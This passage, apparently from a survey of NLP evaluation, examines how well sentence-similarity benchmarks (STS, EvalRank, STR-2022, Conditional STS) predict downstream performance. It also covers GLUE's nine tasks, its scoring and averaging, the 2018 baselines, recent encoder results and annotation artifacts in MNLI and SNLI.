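
In the larger experiment, which covers 67 sentence models, the correlation is positive instead of negative. STS Benchmark scores correlate with SST2 accuracy at +0.40, and the correlations across eight classification tasks range from 0.21 to 0.53. STS scores therefore carry some information about these tasks, but not much. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because STS and the other tasks use sentences from different sources, and because STS tests abilities that most applications don't need, such as ranking two barely related pairs correctly.

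Their choice of tasks matters. They left out the paraphrase and entailment tasks, which STS seems most likely to predict, because these resemble STS too closely. Most of the remaining eight are about sentiment or opinion. "A superb thriller" and "a dreadful thriller" share a topic but express opposite opinions, so a model that places them close together may do well on STS but poorly on sentiment tasks.

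### What whitening does

BERT-whitening tops the STS column although the network underneath is the one that comes fifth with plain averaging. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, start from a known defect of BERT's vectors, which crowd into a narrow cone and so all have high cosines with each other. Their remedy has three steps. For sentence vectors x₁ to x_N, written as rows:

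1. Compute the average vector μ and subtract it from every x.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ(xᵢ − μ), which records how much each position varies and how far positions vary together, and factor it as Σ = UΛUᵀ. U is a rotation, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each rotated axis.
3. Replace each vector by x̃ = (x − μ)UΛ^(−1/2), which rotates it and divides each axis by its standard deviation.

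Whitening gives every position in the sentence vectors an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and removes the correlations between positions. The normalisation that Eger and colleagues tried rescaled each position separately, so it left those correlations in place.

Four invented sentence vectors, (12, 1), (12, −1), (8, 1) and (8, −1), have pairwise cosines between 0.97 and 1.00. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first position has variance 4 and the second variance 1, and they are uncorrelated, so U changes nothing and whitening only halves the first number. The result is (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose pairwise cosines are 0 or −1. The original cosines were high because all four vectors shared a large component, which hid the differences between the sentences.

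On the STS Benchmark, whitening raised the score of averaged BERT vectors from 59.0 to 68.2 when Su and colleagues estimated μ and Σ from NLI sentences, and to 71.3 when they estimated them from the sentences of the dataset under test. Estimating from the test sentences uses no human ratings, but many applications won't have all their future sentences in advance. On SICK, whitening lowered the score from 63.8 to 60.6. Keeping only the 256 axes with the largest variance, out of 768, cut storage to a third and gave a score of 71.4 on the STS Benchmark.

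These gains don't carry over to classification. Wang and colleagues compared models with and without post-processing of this kind. It improved every sentence model's STS Benchmark score, but the models without it did better in 88% of comparisons on SST2 and 97% on MPQA, an opinion task. The lack of improvement in classification makes sense because whitening is a reversible linear change unless it drops axes, so a logistic regression can reach the same decisions from either set of vectors.

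They also split the STS data into overlapping rating bands (0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5) and found that post-processing helped mainly in the 0 to 2 band. Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, another model trained to produce embeddings, beat the baselines in every band. Post-processing probably helps with unrelated sentences because they have little in common apart from the component that all BERT vectors share, so that component largely determines their cosine similarity, and removing it makes the score reflect their real differences. Close paraphrases already have nearly the same vector, so removing the shared component adds little information. Spearman correlation weights all pairs equally, so ordering the unrelated pairs better can raise the overall correlation a lot.

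Changing the similarity measure also changes how the models rank. Wang and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with 1/(1 + ‖x − y‖), which depends on the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between two vectors.

| Model | Rank by cosine | Rank by Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 1 | 2 |
| SimCSE | 2 | 1 |
| BERT-whitening | 3 | 5 |
| BERT-flow | 4 | 4 |
| BERT-avg | 5 | 3 |

For vectors of length 1, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos(x, y), so Euclidean distance and cosine would order the pairs identically. The change in ranking must therefore come from the vectors' lengths, which cosine ignores. Wang and colleagues conclude that some models overfit to cosine. That seems a little harsh on whitening, which its inventors designed for cosine and which should help anyone who searches by cosine. But the result shows, as Eger and colleagues' normalising did, that an STS ranking can change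 even when the models stay the same.

### EvalRank

The alternative in *Just Rank* tests only whether close pairs are close. Wang and colleagues collected the pairs with the top 25% of ratings from the STS Benchmark and from a newer relatedness dataset, which gave 6,989 positive pairs, and pooled all the sentences of both datasets into a background set of 24,957. For each positive pair, the program takes one sentence, sorts the background sentences by cosine, and notes the position of its partner, rankᵢ. Over m pairs the scores are

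MRR = (1/m) Σ 1/rankᵢ

Hits@k = the share of pairs with rankᵢ ≤ k

If the partners of three sentences rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53 and Hits@3 is 2/3. A model only has to place each sentence closer to its partner than to unrelated sentences, and it gets no credit for ordering the unrelated pairs correctly.

The table shows how well each test's ranking of the 67 models matches their ranking on the downstream tasks.

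| Downstream task | STS Benchmark | EvalRank (MRR) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SST2 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews, SST5 (five grades) | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Film reviews, MR | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Product reviews, CR | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Opinion polarity, MPQA | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Subjective or objective, SUBJ | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Question type, TREC | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Purpose of a scientific citation, SciCite | 0.33 | 0.66 |

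Most of this improvement comes from the scoring method rather than better data. When Wang and colleagues built EvalRank from STS Benchmark pairs alone, its correlation with SST2 performance was still 0.73, compared with 0.40 for the usual score on the same benchmark.

Part of the gap also comes from the choice of models in *Just Rank*. Nearly half of the 67 are post-processed versions, and post-processing inflates their STS scores without improving downstream performance. Across the 34 models without post-processing, the correlations are 0.66 to 0.86 for EvalRank, 0.38 to 0.63 for the STS Benchmark and 0.57 to 0.72 for the 2016 STS data. The 2016 data may do better than the STS Benchmark because its organisers chose many pairs by closeness in meaning instead of shared spelling, though *Just Rank* doesn't test this.

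EvalRank also has weaknesses. It is a search test, but all eight tasks used to validate it are single-sentence classification tasks. It also ranks plain averaged BERT (MRR 68.0) above Sentence-BERT (64.1), a result that someone building a search over similar sentences would want to double-check. Its premise that only highly similar pairs matter fits poorly with the 2016 experiment, where the measure based on low-rated pairs did well and the one based on high-rated pairs did worst.

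### Translation scoring and passage search

Abe, Yokoi and colleagues (2022), in *Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?*, compared 23 methods, from word counts to SimCSE, on STS and on two tasks closer to the uses the STS organisers had in mind. In the first task, a method scores a machine translation by its similarity to a human one, and is judged by how well its scores correlate with human quality judgements. In the second, passage retrieval, a method re-orders 1,000 candidate passages for a search query. The methods' ranking on STS correlated at 0.40 with their ranking on translation scoring and at 0.83 with their ranking on retrieval.

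The 0.83 is the best evidence for STS in any of these experiments, but the methods range from very crude to quite modern, and almost any reasonable test would rank them roughly correctly. The figure is less useful for choosing among the top five. A version of Sentence-BERT beat BERTScore, which compares two sentences word by word using BERT's vectors, by 0.86 to 0.55 on STS but lost to it by 0.66 to 0.76 on translation.

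They then tested three possible causes by cutting the application data into subsets and checking whether the gap shrank when the subset resembled STS.

| Possible cause | Translation scoring | Passage retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (STS sentences are short) | The correlation fell as sentences got longer | No trend |
| Vocabulary (low or high overlap with STS words) | 0.28 and 0.27, no difference | 0.67 and 0.85 |
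| Granularity of the ratings | Only STS pairs rated above 3 predicted results well | Not tested, since its labels are yes or no |

Abe and colleagues present length, vocabulary and granularity as contributing factors. The evidence is patchy, since length and vocabulary each mattered in only one of the two tasks, and they say that future work should check for causal effects. Granularity is the most convincing factor. Modern translations are nearly all similar to the reference, so the task is to tell good ones from slightly wrong ones. In one example, the reference is "Fresh fruit was replaced with cheaper dried fruit" and the machine translation is "Fresh fruit is cheap dried fruit instead". Human judges scored this translation well below average, while SimCSE gave the pair a similarity of 0.82. The STS scale groups such cases together near the top, and performance on pairs rated below 3 had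 almost no relation, or a negative one, to performance on translation. This supports the emphasis on similar pairs in *Just Rank*, at least for translation.

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (Barančíková and Bojar, 2025) compared nine encoders, including a BERT with random weights, before and after fine-tuning. It used each encoder to score English-to-Czech translations in two ways. The first was the cosine similarity between the translation and the human reference. The second was COMET, which fine-tunes the encoder, with a small network on top, to predict human quality scores. The last two columns show how well these scores correlate with human judgements of individual translations from 2022.

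| Encoder | STS (three Czech datasets) | Frozen, cosine | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 87.8 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| LaBSE | 82.9 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| mE5 | 78.4 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| RetroMAE | 76.3 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Czert | 74.8 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| RobeCzech | 70.3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| FERNET | 65.5 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| BERT with random weights | 60.5 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| XLM-R | 57.9 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The rank correlation with STS is 0.83 for the frozen scores and about −0.2 for the fine-tuned ones. On the 2021 translations, the correlations are 0.53 and −0.35. So STS did predict which vectors would work better when compared by cosine similarity, though none worked very well. It was no help in choosing which encoder to fine-tune. In the extreme case, XLM-R, the raw vectors are so alike that even randomly matched sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.99, yet the model ties for first place after fine-tuning.

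Size complicates the comparison, because SimCSE and RetroMAE are small models and XLM-R is a large one. Barančíková and Bojar also suggest that SimCSE's vectors leave less room to adjust because they are already shaped for similarity. They didn't test either explanation.

### What "similar" leaves open

Part of the problem may be the question raters are asked. Wang and colleagues argue that similarity is not defined well enough. Raters have to decide for themselves whether to judge similarity or the looser notion of relatedness, and on the STS scale they have to distinguish a 2 (some shared details) from a 1 (same topic).

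Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, argue that these two categories mix relatedness into a scale meant to measure similarity. They restrict similarity to paraphrase and entailment, and use relatedness for every kind of closeness in meaning. "There was a lemon tree next to the house" and "The boy enjoyed reading under the lemon tree" are closely related, but neither paraphrases or entails the other.

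The STR-2022 dataset measures relatedness without a rating scale. A rater sees four sentence pairs and picks the most and the least related. If the rater picks a as most and d as least, that answer gives five comparisons (a over b, a over c, a over d, b over d, c over d). Each of the 5,500 pairs appears in about eight such sets, and two people judge each set. A pair's score is the share of judgements that chose it as most related minus the share that chose it as least related, so a pair with 10 "most" and 2 "least" out of 16 judgements gets 0.5 before rescaling to between 0 and 1. To check reliability, the researchers split the judgements into two halves at random, scored the pairs from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation over 1,000 splits was 0.84.

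They also re-rated 250 pairs from STS. Within each one-point band of the STS scale, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.19 to 0.49. These correlations are less bad than they sound, because each band has just 50 pairs with nearly the same STS rating, and noise alone would change much of their order.

In *Just Rank*, the scoring method mattered more than how the data was collected. STR-2022 was better annotated than the STS sets, but its results on the usual correlation test correlated negatively with performance on all eight downstream tasks, from −0.08 to −0.30, worse than any of the STS sets. When EvalRank used the top pairs from STR-2022, however, it predicted performance on MR better than it did with the top pairs from the STS Benchmark, 0.83 to 0.76.

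*Conditional STS* tries to remove the ambiguity by stating which aspect to compare. According to *C-STS* (2023), an ordinary STS rating is in effect a weighted average over aspects c of the two sentences:

similarity(s₁, s₂) = Σ w_c · sim_c(s₁, s₂), with the weights adding up to 1

A sentence pair's overall similarity score depends on how the rater weights different aspects of the sentences. Suppose "A girl in a red coat is feeding ducks" and "A girl in a red coat is waiting for a tram" have a similarity of 5 for clothing and 1 for activity. A rater who weights the two equally gives 3, one who puts 80% of the weight on activity gives 1.8, and neither is wrong. In the conditional task, raters judge each pair from 1 to 5 on a stated condition only, such as "the colour of the coat". *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) sums up the question as "similar in what respect?" and objects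 that the scale still has no principled boundary between similar and dissimilar.

Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, re-annotated the Conditional STS validation set and disagreed with the original labels on 55% of the items. They attribute this to annotation errors, badly defined conditions and an unclear task definition. Conditional STS also doesn't test plain sentence embeddings, because a fixed vector per sentence gives the same cosine whatever the condition. The model has to take the condition as an input too.

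### STS as a cheap check

Wang and colleagues criticize similarity tests but don't think researchers should discard them, since matching human judgments of similarity is a reasonable goal. The tests also require few resources. *Comply* (2025), which builds sentence vectors with a method inspired by the fruit fly's sense of smell, uses STS because it evaluates embeddings directly, without a classifier or clustering step that could affect the result. *TextME* (2026) uses STS to choose the embedding model that the rest of a larger system will depend on. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, averages 68.3 over six STS sets, while Qwen3-Embed-4B, a text embedding model, averages 90.4. This 22-point gap is a good reason to prefer the text model for comparing sentences by cosine similarity.

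Similarity scores can also change when the test sentences are reworded. *PTEB* (2025) tested current embedding models on sentences paraphrased by a language model. All of them scored lower on average, by up to 5%, and the largest fall was on the 2012 data. If the paraphrases keep the meaning, the human ratings should still apply, and the fall suggests that the original scores depended partly on wording. Faulty paraphrases would also lower the scores. The ranking of models can stay the same, however. Three sizes of the Qwen3 embedding model scored 81.4, 84.3 and 84.9 on the original sentences and 77.2, 78.7 and 79.9 on the paraphrased ones.

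STS scores also depend on the evaluation code. *ReverseEOL* (2026) uses an older STS script instead of MTEB's because the two give inconsistent results. Many recent models also expect a short instruction before each sentence, and *One prompt is not enough* (2026) measures the effect of its wording. On STS data from 2015, the multilingual model E5-large scored from 0.67 to 0.91 depending on the instruction. This range is as large as the gap between CLIP and Qwen3, so an STS comparison between two models means little unless it also reports their instructions.

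## GLUE: nine tasks and one average

SentEval and the cosine tests on STS data need a model that turns each sentence into a vector, but GLUE accepts answers produced by any method. Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote *Just Rank*) released it in 2018 as nine English tasks, plus a website that scores submissions and averages the results into one number.

Most models for understanding sentences at the time handled a single task and did badly on text from an unfamiliar source. Wang and colleagues wanted GLUE to reward general knowledge of English that a model can reuse across tasks, so they included several tasks with very little training data, where they expected models without pretraining to fall behind. They used existing datasets for all nine tasks because researchers already accepted them as difficult and interesting.

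GLUE's designers didn't build on SentEval, partly because it excludes cross-encoders and partly because they thought its tasks were too alike and too easy. Four of the tasks (two on film reviews, one on product reviews, and one on telling subjective from objective sentences) are close to sentiment analysis. On two others, opinion polarity and question type, systems already scored too high for a useful comparison. All six are among the eight tasks that *Just Rank* later used to validate similarity tests.

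### The nine tasks

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical English | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
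| STS-B | How similar two sentences are (the STS Benchmark) | 5,700 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
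| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces a pronoun | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

CoLA takes its sentences from books and articles on linguistic theory. To give an invented example, "The gardener put the rake in the shed" is acceptable and "The gardener put the rake" isn't, because "put" needs a place. The two classes differ in size, so accuracy would flatter a system that always gives the commoner answer. The Matthews correlation avoids this:

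MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √( (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) )

TP and TN count the acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the system labels correctly. FP counts the unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN the acceptable ones it rejects. Guessing gives an MCC of 0, and a perfect system gets 1. Suppose a test has 70 acceptable and 30 unacceptable sentences, and a system correctly labels 65 of the acceptable ones and 15 of the unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its MCC is (65×15 − 15×5) / √(80×70×30×20) = 900/1,833 ≈ 0.49, or 49 on GLUE's 100-point scale. CoLA scores therefore look much worse than the accuracies next to them.

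MNLI and RTE both test natural language inference. MNLI draws on ten kinds of text, including transcribed speech, fiction and government reports. It has one test set from the same sources as its training data ("matched") and one from other sources ("mismatched"). RTE combines data from four older contests. BERT-large scores 86.7 on matched MNLI but 70.1 on RTE, even though RTE has two labels to MNLI's three and should be easier to guess. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, attribute the gap to the size of the training sets, as MNLI has 393,000 examples and RTE has 2,500.

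For QNLI, Wang and colleagues started from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph. In an invented example, the question is "When did the bridge open?" The sentence "The bridge carried its first trains in 1932" counts as containing the answer, and "Work on the bridge began in 1924" doesn't. A system could do well on such pairs by picking whichever sentence shares the most words with the question. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues kept the cases where the sentence most similar to the question, judged by averaged word vectors, was the wrong one. They then added an equal number of cases where the most similar sentence was the right one but another came close. Their first release still allowed an easier solution, so they replaced that release. BERT-large scored 1.6 points higher on the new test set, and QNLI scores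 from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

### WNLI

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In the invented sentence "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" is the ladder. If "long" is changed to "short", "it" is the van. The challenge's designers wrote such sentences by hand so that systems couldn't find the answer from simple word statistics. Wang and colleagues turned each one into sentence pairs by replacing the pronoun with each candidate. "The ladder was too long" follows from the original sentence, and "The van was too long" doesn't.

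WNLI's training set has equal numbers of both labels, but 65% of its test pairs are "not entailment". Some second sentences in the development set also appear in the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training data gets those pairs wrong. One of the 2018 baselines scored 9.9% on the development set, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

On the WNLI test set, none of the baselines beat the 65.1% that a system gets by always answering "not entailment", so Wang and colleagues gave them all that score. *BERT* (2018) reports submitting the same constant answer. By May 2019 no system on the leaderboard had done better. Several research groups excused their results by calling the task broken. Nangia and Bowman disagree because people get nearly all of it right. They think it exposes a real weakness of models on tasks with little data and no easy cues.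 Both views seem partly right, because the mismatch between the training, development and test sets would hurt a good model too.

### Submitting a system

Teams upload only their predictions, so the organisers never see the model. The website then returns a score for each task, the average that determines the system's leaderboard rank, and separate results on a diagnostic set.

GLUE's test labels are better protected for some tasks than for others. The labels for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI had never been public, but those for the other five tasks were already available elsewhere, so fair results on those five depend on teams' honesty. The daily limit on submissions doesn't stop a team from tuning against the test set over many days. The BERT team submitted only once for each of its two model sizes and chose its settings on the development sets.

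### Working out the average

The leaderboard score is a macro-average, so every task counts equally regardless of size. If a task has two metrics, the website averages them first. These are BERT-large's published test scores.

| Task | Published scores | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | 85.4 accuracy, 89.3 F1 | 87.35 |
| STS-B | 87.6 Pearson, 86.5 Spearman | 87.05 |
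| QQP | 89.3 accuracy, 72.1 F1 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | 86.7 matched, 85.9 mismatched | 86.3 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| RTE | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Sum | | 724.7 |

Dividing 724.7 by 9 gives 80.5, BERT-large's official GLUE score.

WNLI's 146 test examples count as much toward the GLUE average as QQP's 391,000. One more correct answer on WNLI raises that task's accuracy by 100/146 = 0.68 points and the average by 0.68/9 ≈ 0.08 points. Starting from BERT-large's scores, a system would need roughly 1,200 to 1,900 more correct answers on QQP to gain as much, depending on which kind of error it corrected. Ten more correct answers on WNLI would have raised BERT-large's average to about 81.3 without any change on the other eight tasks.

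The average also combines different metrics. A one-point gain in Matthews correlation, accuracy or Pearson correlation counts the same, though these gains may not be equally hard to achieve.

Small changes in the averaging rule produce different scores for the same system. *BERT* reports an average of 82.1 for BERT-large alongside the official score of 80.5. The 82.1 average leaves out WNLI and uses only F1 for MRPC and QQP and only Spearman for STS-B. These choices give 82.1 only if the two MNLI scores count as separate columns. Leaving out WNLI and otherwise following the website's method gives 82.45.

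### The 2018 baselines

The first GLUE scores no longer reflect what models can do, but they show how the average behaves. The basic model was a recurrent network over GloVe word vectors that encoded each sentence separately. Wang and colleagues then added attention, which compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other, or replaced the GloVe vectors with ELMo's. They trained each version on one task at a time and on all the tasks together. They also froze five ready-made sentence encoders and trained a small classifier for each task, as SentEval does.

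The best model used attention and ELMo, was trained on all the tasks together, and scored 70.0. Without ELMo or attention, training on all the tasks helped very little, scoring 64.2 against 63.9 for single-task training. The single-task models might have scored higher if each had been tuned for its own task. GenSen was the best frozen encoder at 66.2, and averaged GloVe vectors scored 58.9.

The table gives task scores after averaging paired metrics.

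| Task | Trained on all tasks, attention and ELMo | Trained on one task, ELMo | GenSen, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 35.0 | 7.7 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| MRPC | 81.2 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| STS-B | 73.3 | 62.1 | 79.3 |
| QQP | 73.7 | 75.7 | 71.4 |
| MNLI | 74.3 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 50.1 | 59.2 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Average | 70.0 | 66.4 | 66.2 |

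GenSen and the single-task ELMo models are only 0.2 points apart on the average, but their scores on individual tasks differ widely. GenSen had the best STS-B score of any baseline (79.3 Pearson, 79.2 Spearman), 17 points ahead of the ELMo model, but was 27 points behind it on CoLA. GenSen is therefore the better choice for finding similar sentences, and the ELMo model for catching ungrammatical ones. Without CoLA, GenSen would lead the average 73.5 to 70.4, so their order depends on whether the benchmark includes a grammar task.

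GenSen's result on CoLA is hard to interpret. Its training included predicting how sentences parse, so one would expect its vectors to hold some grammar. Either they lack the kind CoLA tests, or a small classifier with 8,500 examples couldn't extract it. Training directly on CoLA doesn't fully explain the gap between GenSen and the ELMo model. The recurrent network with GloVe vectors also trained on CoLA and scored only 15.7, so most of the advantage came from ELMo.

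### The diagnostic set

GLUE has a tenth dataset that doesn't count towards the average. Wang and colleagues wrote it to test which features of language a model handles. They took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited them into pairs that differ only slightly. They labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise, giving about 1,100 inference examples.

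One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence entails the first, since someone who has never seen a hummingbird can't have seen one sitting still, but the first doesn't entail the second. Every example has tags for the phenomena it involves, which here are quantifiers and double negation. The tags fall into four groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world.

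The test uses each model's MNLI classifier with no further training. The metric, R₃, extends the Matthews correlation to three labels:

R₃ = ( c·s − Σ pₖtₖ ) / √( (s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²) )

In the formula, s is the number of examples and c is the number of correct answers. For each label k, pₖ is how often the system predicts k and tₖ is how often k is the correct label. In this dataset, 42% of the examples are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. If a system always answers "entailment" on 100 such examples, the numerator is 42×100 − 100×42 = 0. Suppose another system predicts the three labels 50, 30 and 20 times and gets 55 right. Its score is (5,500 − 3,610) / √(6,200 × 6,482) ≈ 0.30.

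The best baseline scored 28 on the diagnostic set's 100-point scale, so it was probably right on a little over half the examples. Six language-processing researchers, who each labelled the same 100 examples, averaged 80. The best baseline used single-task models with attention and ELMo, and its GLUE average was 66.5. The baseline with the highest GLUE average, 70.0, scored only 22 on the diagnostic set.

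Scores on individual phenomena varied widely. The best baseline scored 85 on sentences with words like "all", where Wang and colleagues found that spotting the word is often enough. It scored −26, worse than guessing, on restrictive modifiers, as in "I finished all of my homework due today", which doesn't entail "I finished all of my homework". Models with attention also tended to get the direction of entailment wrong in sentences with words like "no". For example, "I have no pet squirrels" entails "I have no happy pet squirrels", because a negative statement stays true when it covers a narrower group. The models seemed to treat deleting a word as a sign of entailment, and researchers later studied this kind of shortcut in detail.

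Wang and colleagues don't expect a diagnostic score to predict how well a model works in practice, because they picked the examples by hand and inference has no natural distribution of inputs. They recommend comparing different models on the same phenomenon rather than one model's scores across phenomena, since one group of examples may be harder than another. They also tested classifiers that read only the second sentence of each pair. These got 32.7% and 36.4% right, about chance for three labels, so the second sentence alone isn't enough to predict the label.

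### GLUE in 2025 and 2026

The average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 80.5 with BERT in late 2018 and 83.9 by May 2019. The benchmark's creators soon followed it with a harder suite, *SuperGLUE* (2019). CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, reports minimal new submissions to both leaderboards since 2022. The page mostly covers SuperGLUE, so it is weak evidence about GLUE, but it fits current practice. Researchers now compute GLUE scores on the development sets, where they have the labels, so they don't need the website. *EmbBERT* (2025), which presents a model for devices with under 2 MB of memory, uses the development data as its test set because the real test labels aren't public.

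Large language models are now evaluated on other benchmarks, but developers of new encoders, the smaller models that classify and embed text, still report GLUE. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the encoder ModernBERT. It acknowledges that many regard GLUE as saturated, but says it remains one of the most common tests for small encoders and gives a good impression of performance on ordinary classification. *NeoBERT* (2025) reports GLUE because it is widely adopted and makes comparison easy, while granting that its limitations are well known. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses GLUE to test an encoder made from the text-generating model Gemma. *moBERTo* (2026) continues ModernBERT's training on Portuguese text and uses GLUE's English tasks to test how much English the model kept.

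GLUE still separates small models. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.0 for a 31-million-parameter encoder, against 79.0 for a BERT of about the same size. It also notes that in Ettin, a family of encoders trained on the same data, each doubling from 17 to 68 million parameters adds about four points, while going from 400 million to a billion adds only 0.8. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which introduced Ettin, counts 88.9 against ModernBERT's 88.4 as an improvement, but a half-point lead is weak evidence. Near the top, ModernBERT-large scores 90.4, UltraBERT, an encoder from October 2026, scores 91.0, and the older DeBERTaV3-large scores 91.4.

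Comparing models by their GLUE averages is less reliable than it seems. Development-set averages usually leave out WNLI, a convention that *SqueezeBERT* (2020) states explicitly, so they cover eight tasks and aren't comparable with leaderboard scores. For BERT-base, Warner and colleagues list a development-set average of 84.7. *NeoBERT* lists 79.6 in a table of development scores, but that row holds BERT's original test scores. Nearly half the difference comes from QQP, where 71.2 is F1 on the test set and 91.4 is accuracy on the development set. As a result, the NeoBERT model, at 89.0, appears to beat BERT-base by 9.4 points, when its lead on development scores is 4.3.

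Choosing settings on the same data that produces the final score also inflates that score. For each task, Shtopko and colleagues try 40 combinations of five learning rates, two batch sizes and four training lengths, and report the best development score from a single random seed. This follows earlier practice, so it is fair to baselines that had the same search. But RTE's development set has fewer than 300 examples, so the best of 40 scores on it will be partly luck.

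GLUE is also a poor guide to the quality of an encoder's sentence embeddings. DeBERTaV3-base scores 88.1 on GLUE and BERT-base 84.7. But when Warner's team trained both in the same way to search documents with one vector per text, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, and BERT-base scored 38.9. Shtopko and colleagues attribute this to DeBERTaV3's pretraining, in which another model replaces some of the words and DeBERTaV3 predicts whether each word is the original. This doesn't train its last layer to retain which word it was, and averaged sentence vectors depend on that information. Other researchers have blamed DeBERTa's architecture, but versions of DeBERTa pretrained to predict hidden words don't have the problem.

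Shtopko and colleagues add a second training task, in which the model reconstructs each word from the representations of its neighbouring words. Giving this task more weight raises scores on the embedding suite MTEB but lowers them on GLUE. The team chose a weight that keeps most of the GLUE score.

The same conflict appears in models that learn by guessing hidden words. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained encoders of three sizes with different shares of the words hidden. Hiding few words consistently gave better GLUE scores, and hiding half of them gave the best search scores. Their final model trains on text with few words hidden and text with many hidden at once, with a separate output layer for each. They also trained two encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). GLUE scores stopped rising after one or two trillion, although the models kept getting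 better at guessing the hidden words.

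## Shortcut learning on GLUE's inference tasks

BERT-large labels about 86% of MNLI's test pairs correctly. But paid workers wrote the second sentence of every pair to fit a requested label, and their writing habits reveal many of the labels.

### How the writers left cues

MNLI copies the method of an earlier dataset, SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus). A worker reads a premise, which in SNLI is an image caption, and writes three sentences about it, called hypotheses. One must be definitely true (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the hypotheses are, in that order, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

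The labels are all correct, but the sentences reflect quick ways of writing them. Writers could leave out detail to get a sentence that was safely true, add a motive to get one that might or might not be true given the caption, and add "not" to get a false one.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested how much these habits reveal about the label. They removed the premise from every pair and trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words, to predict the label from the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, so if the dataset had no cues, the classifier should score about as well as always guessing the most common label.

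| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

If the three labels are equally common and a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of them contradictions, the fraction is 0.9 / (1/3) = 2.7. A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, would get 3.0 and rank higher. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, which changes the two values to 2.3 and 1.02.

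| Label | Telling words in SNLI | Telling words in MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, instrument, animal | some, something, various |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite | because, popular, many |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, cat | no, never, nothing |

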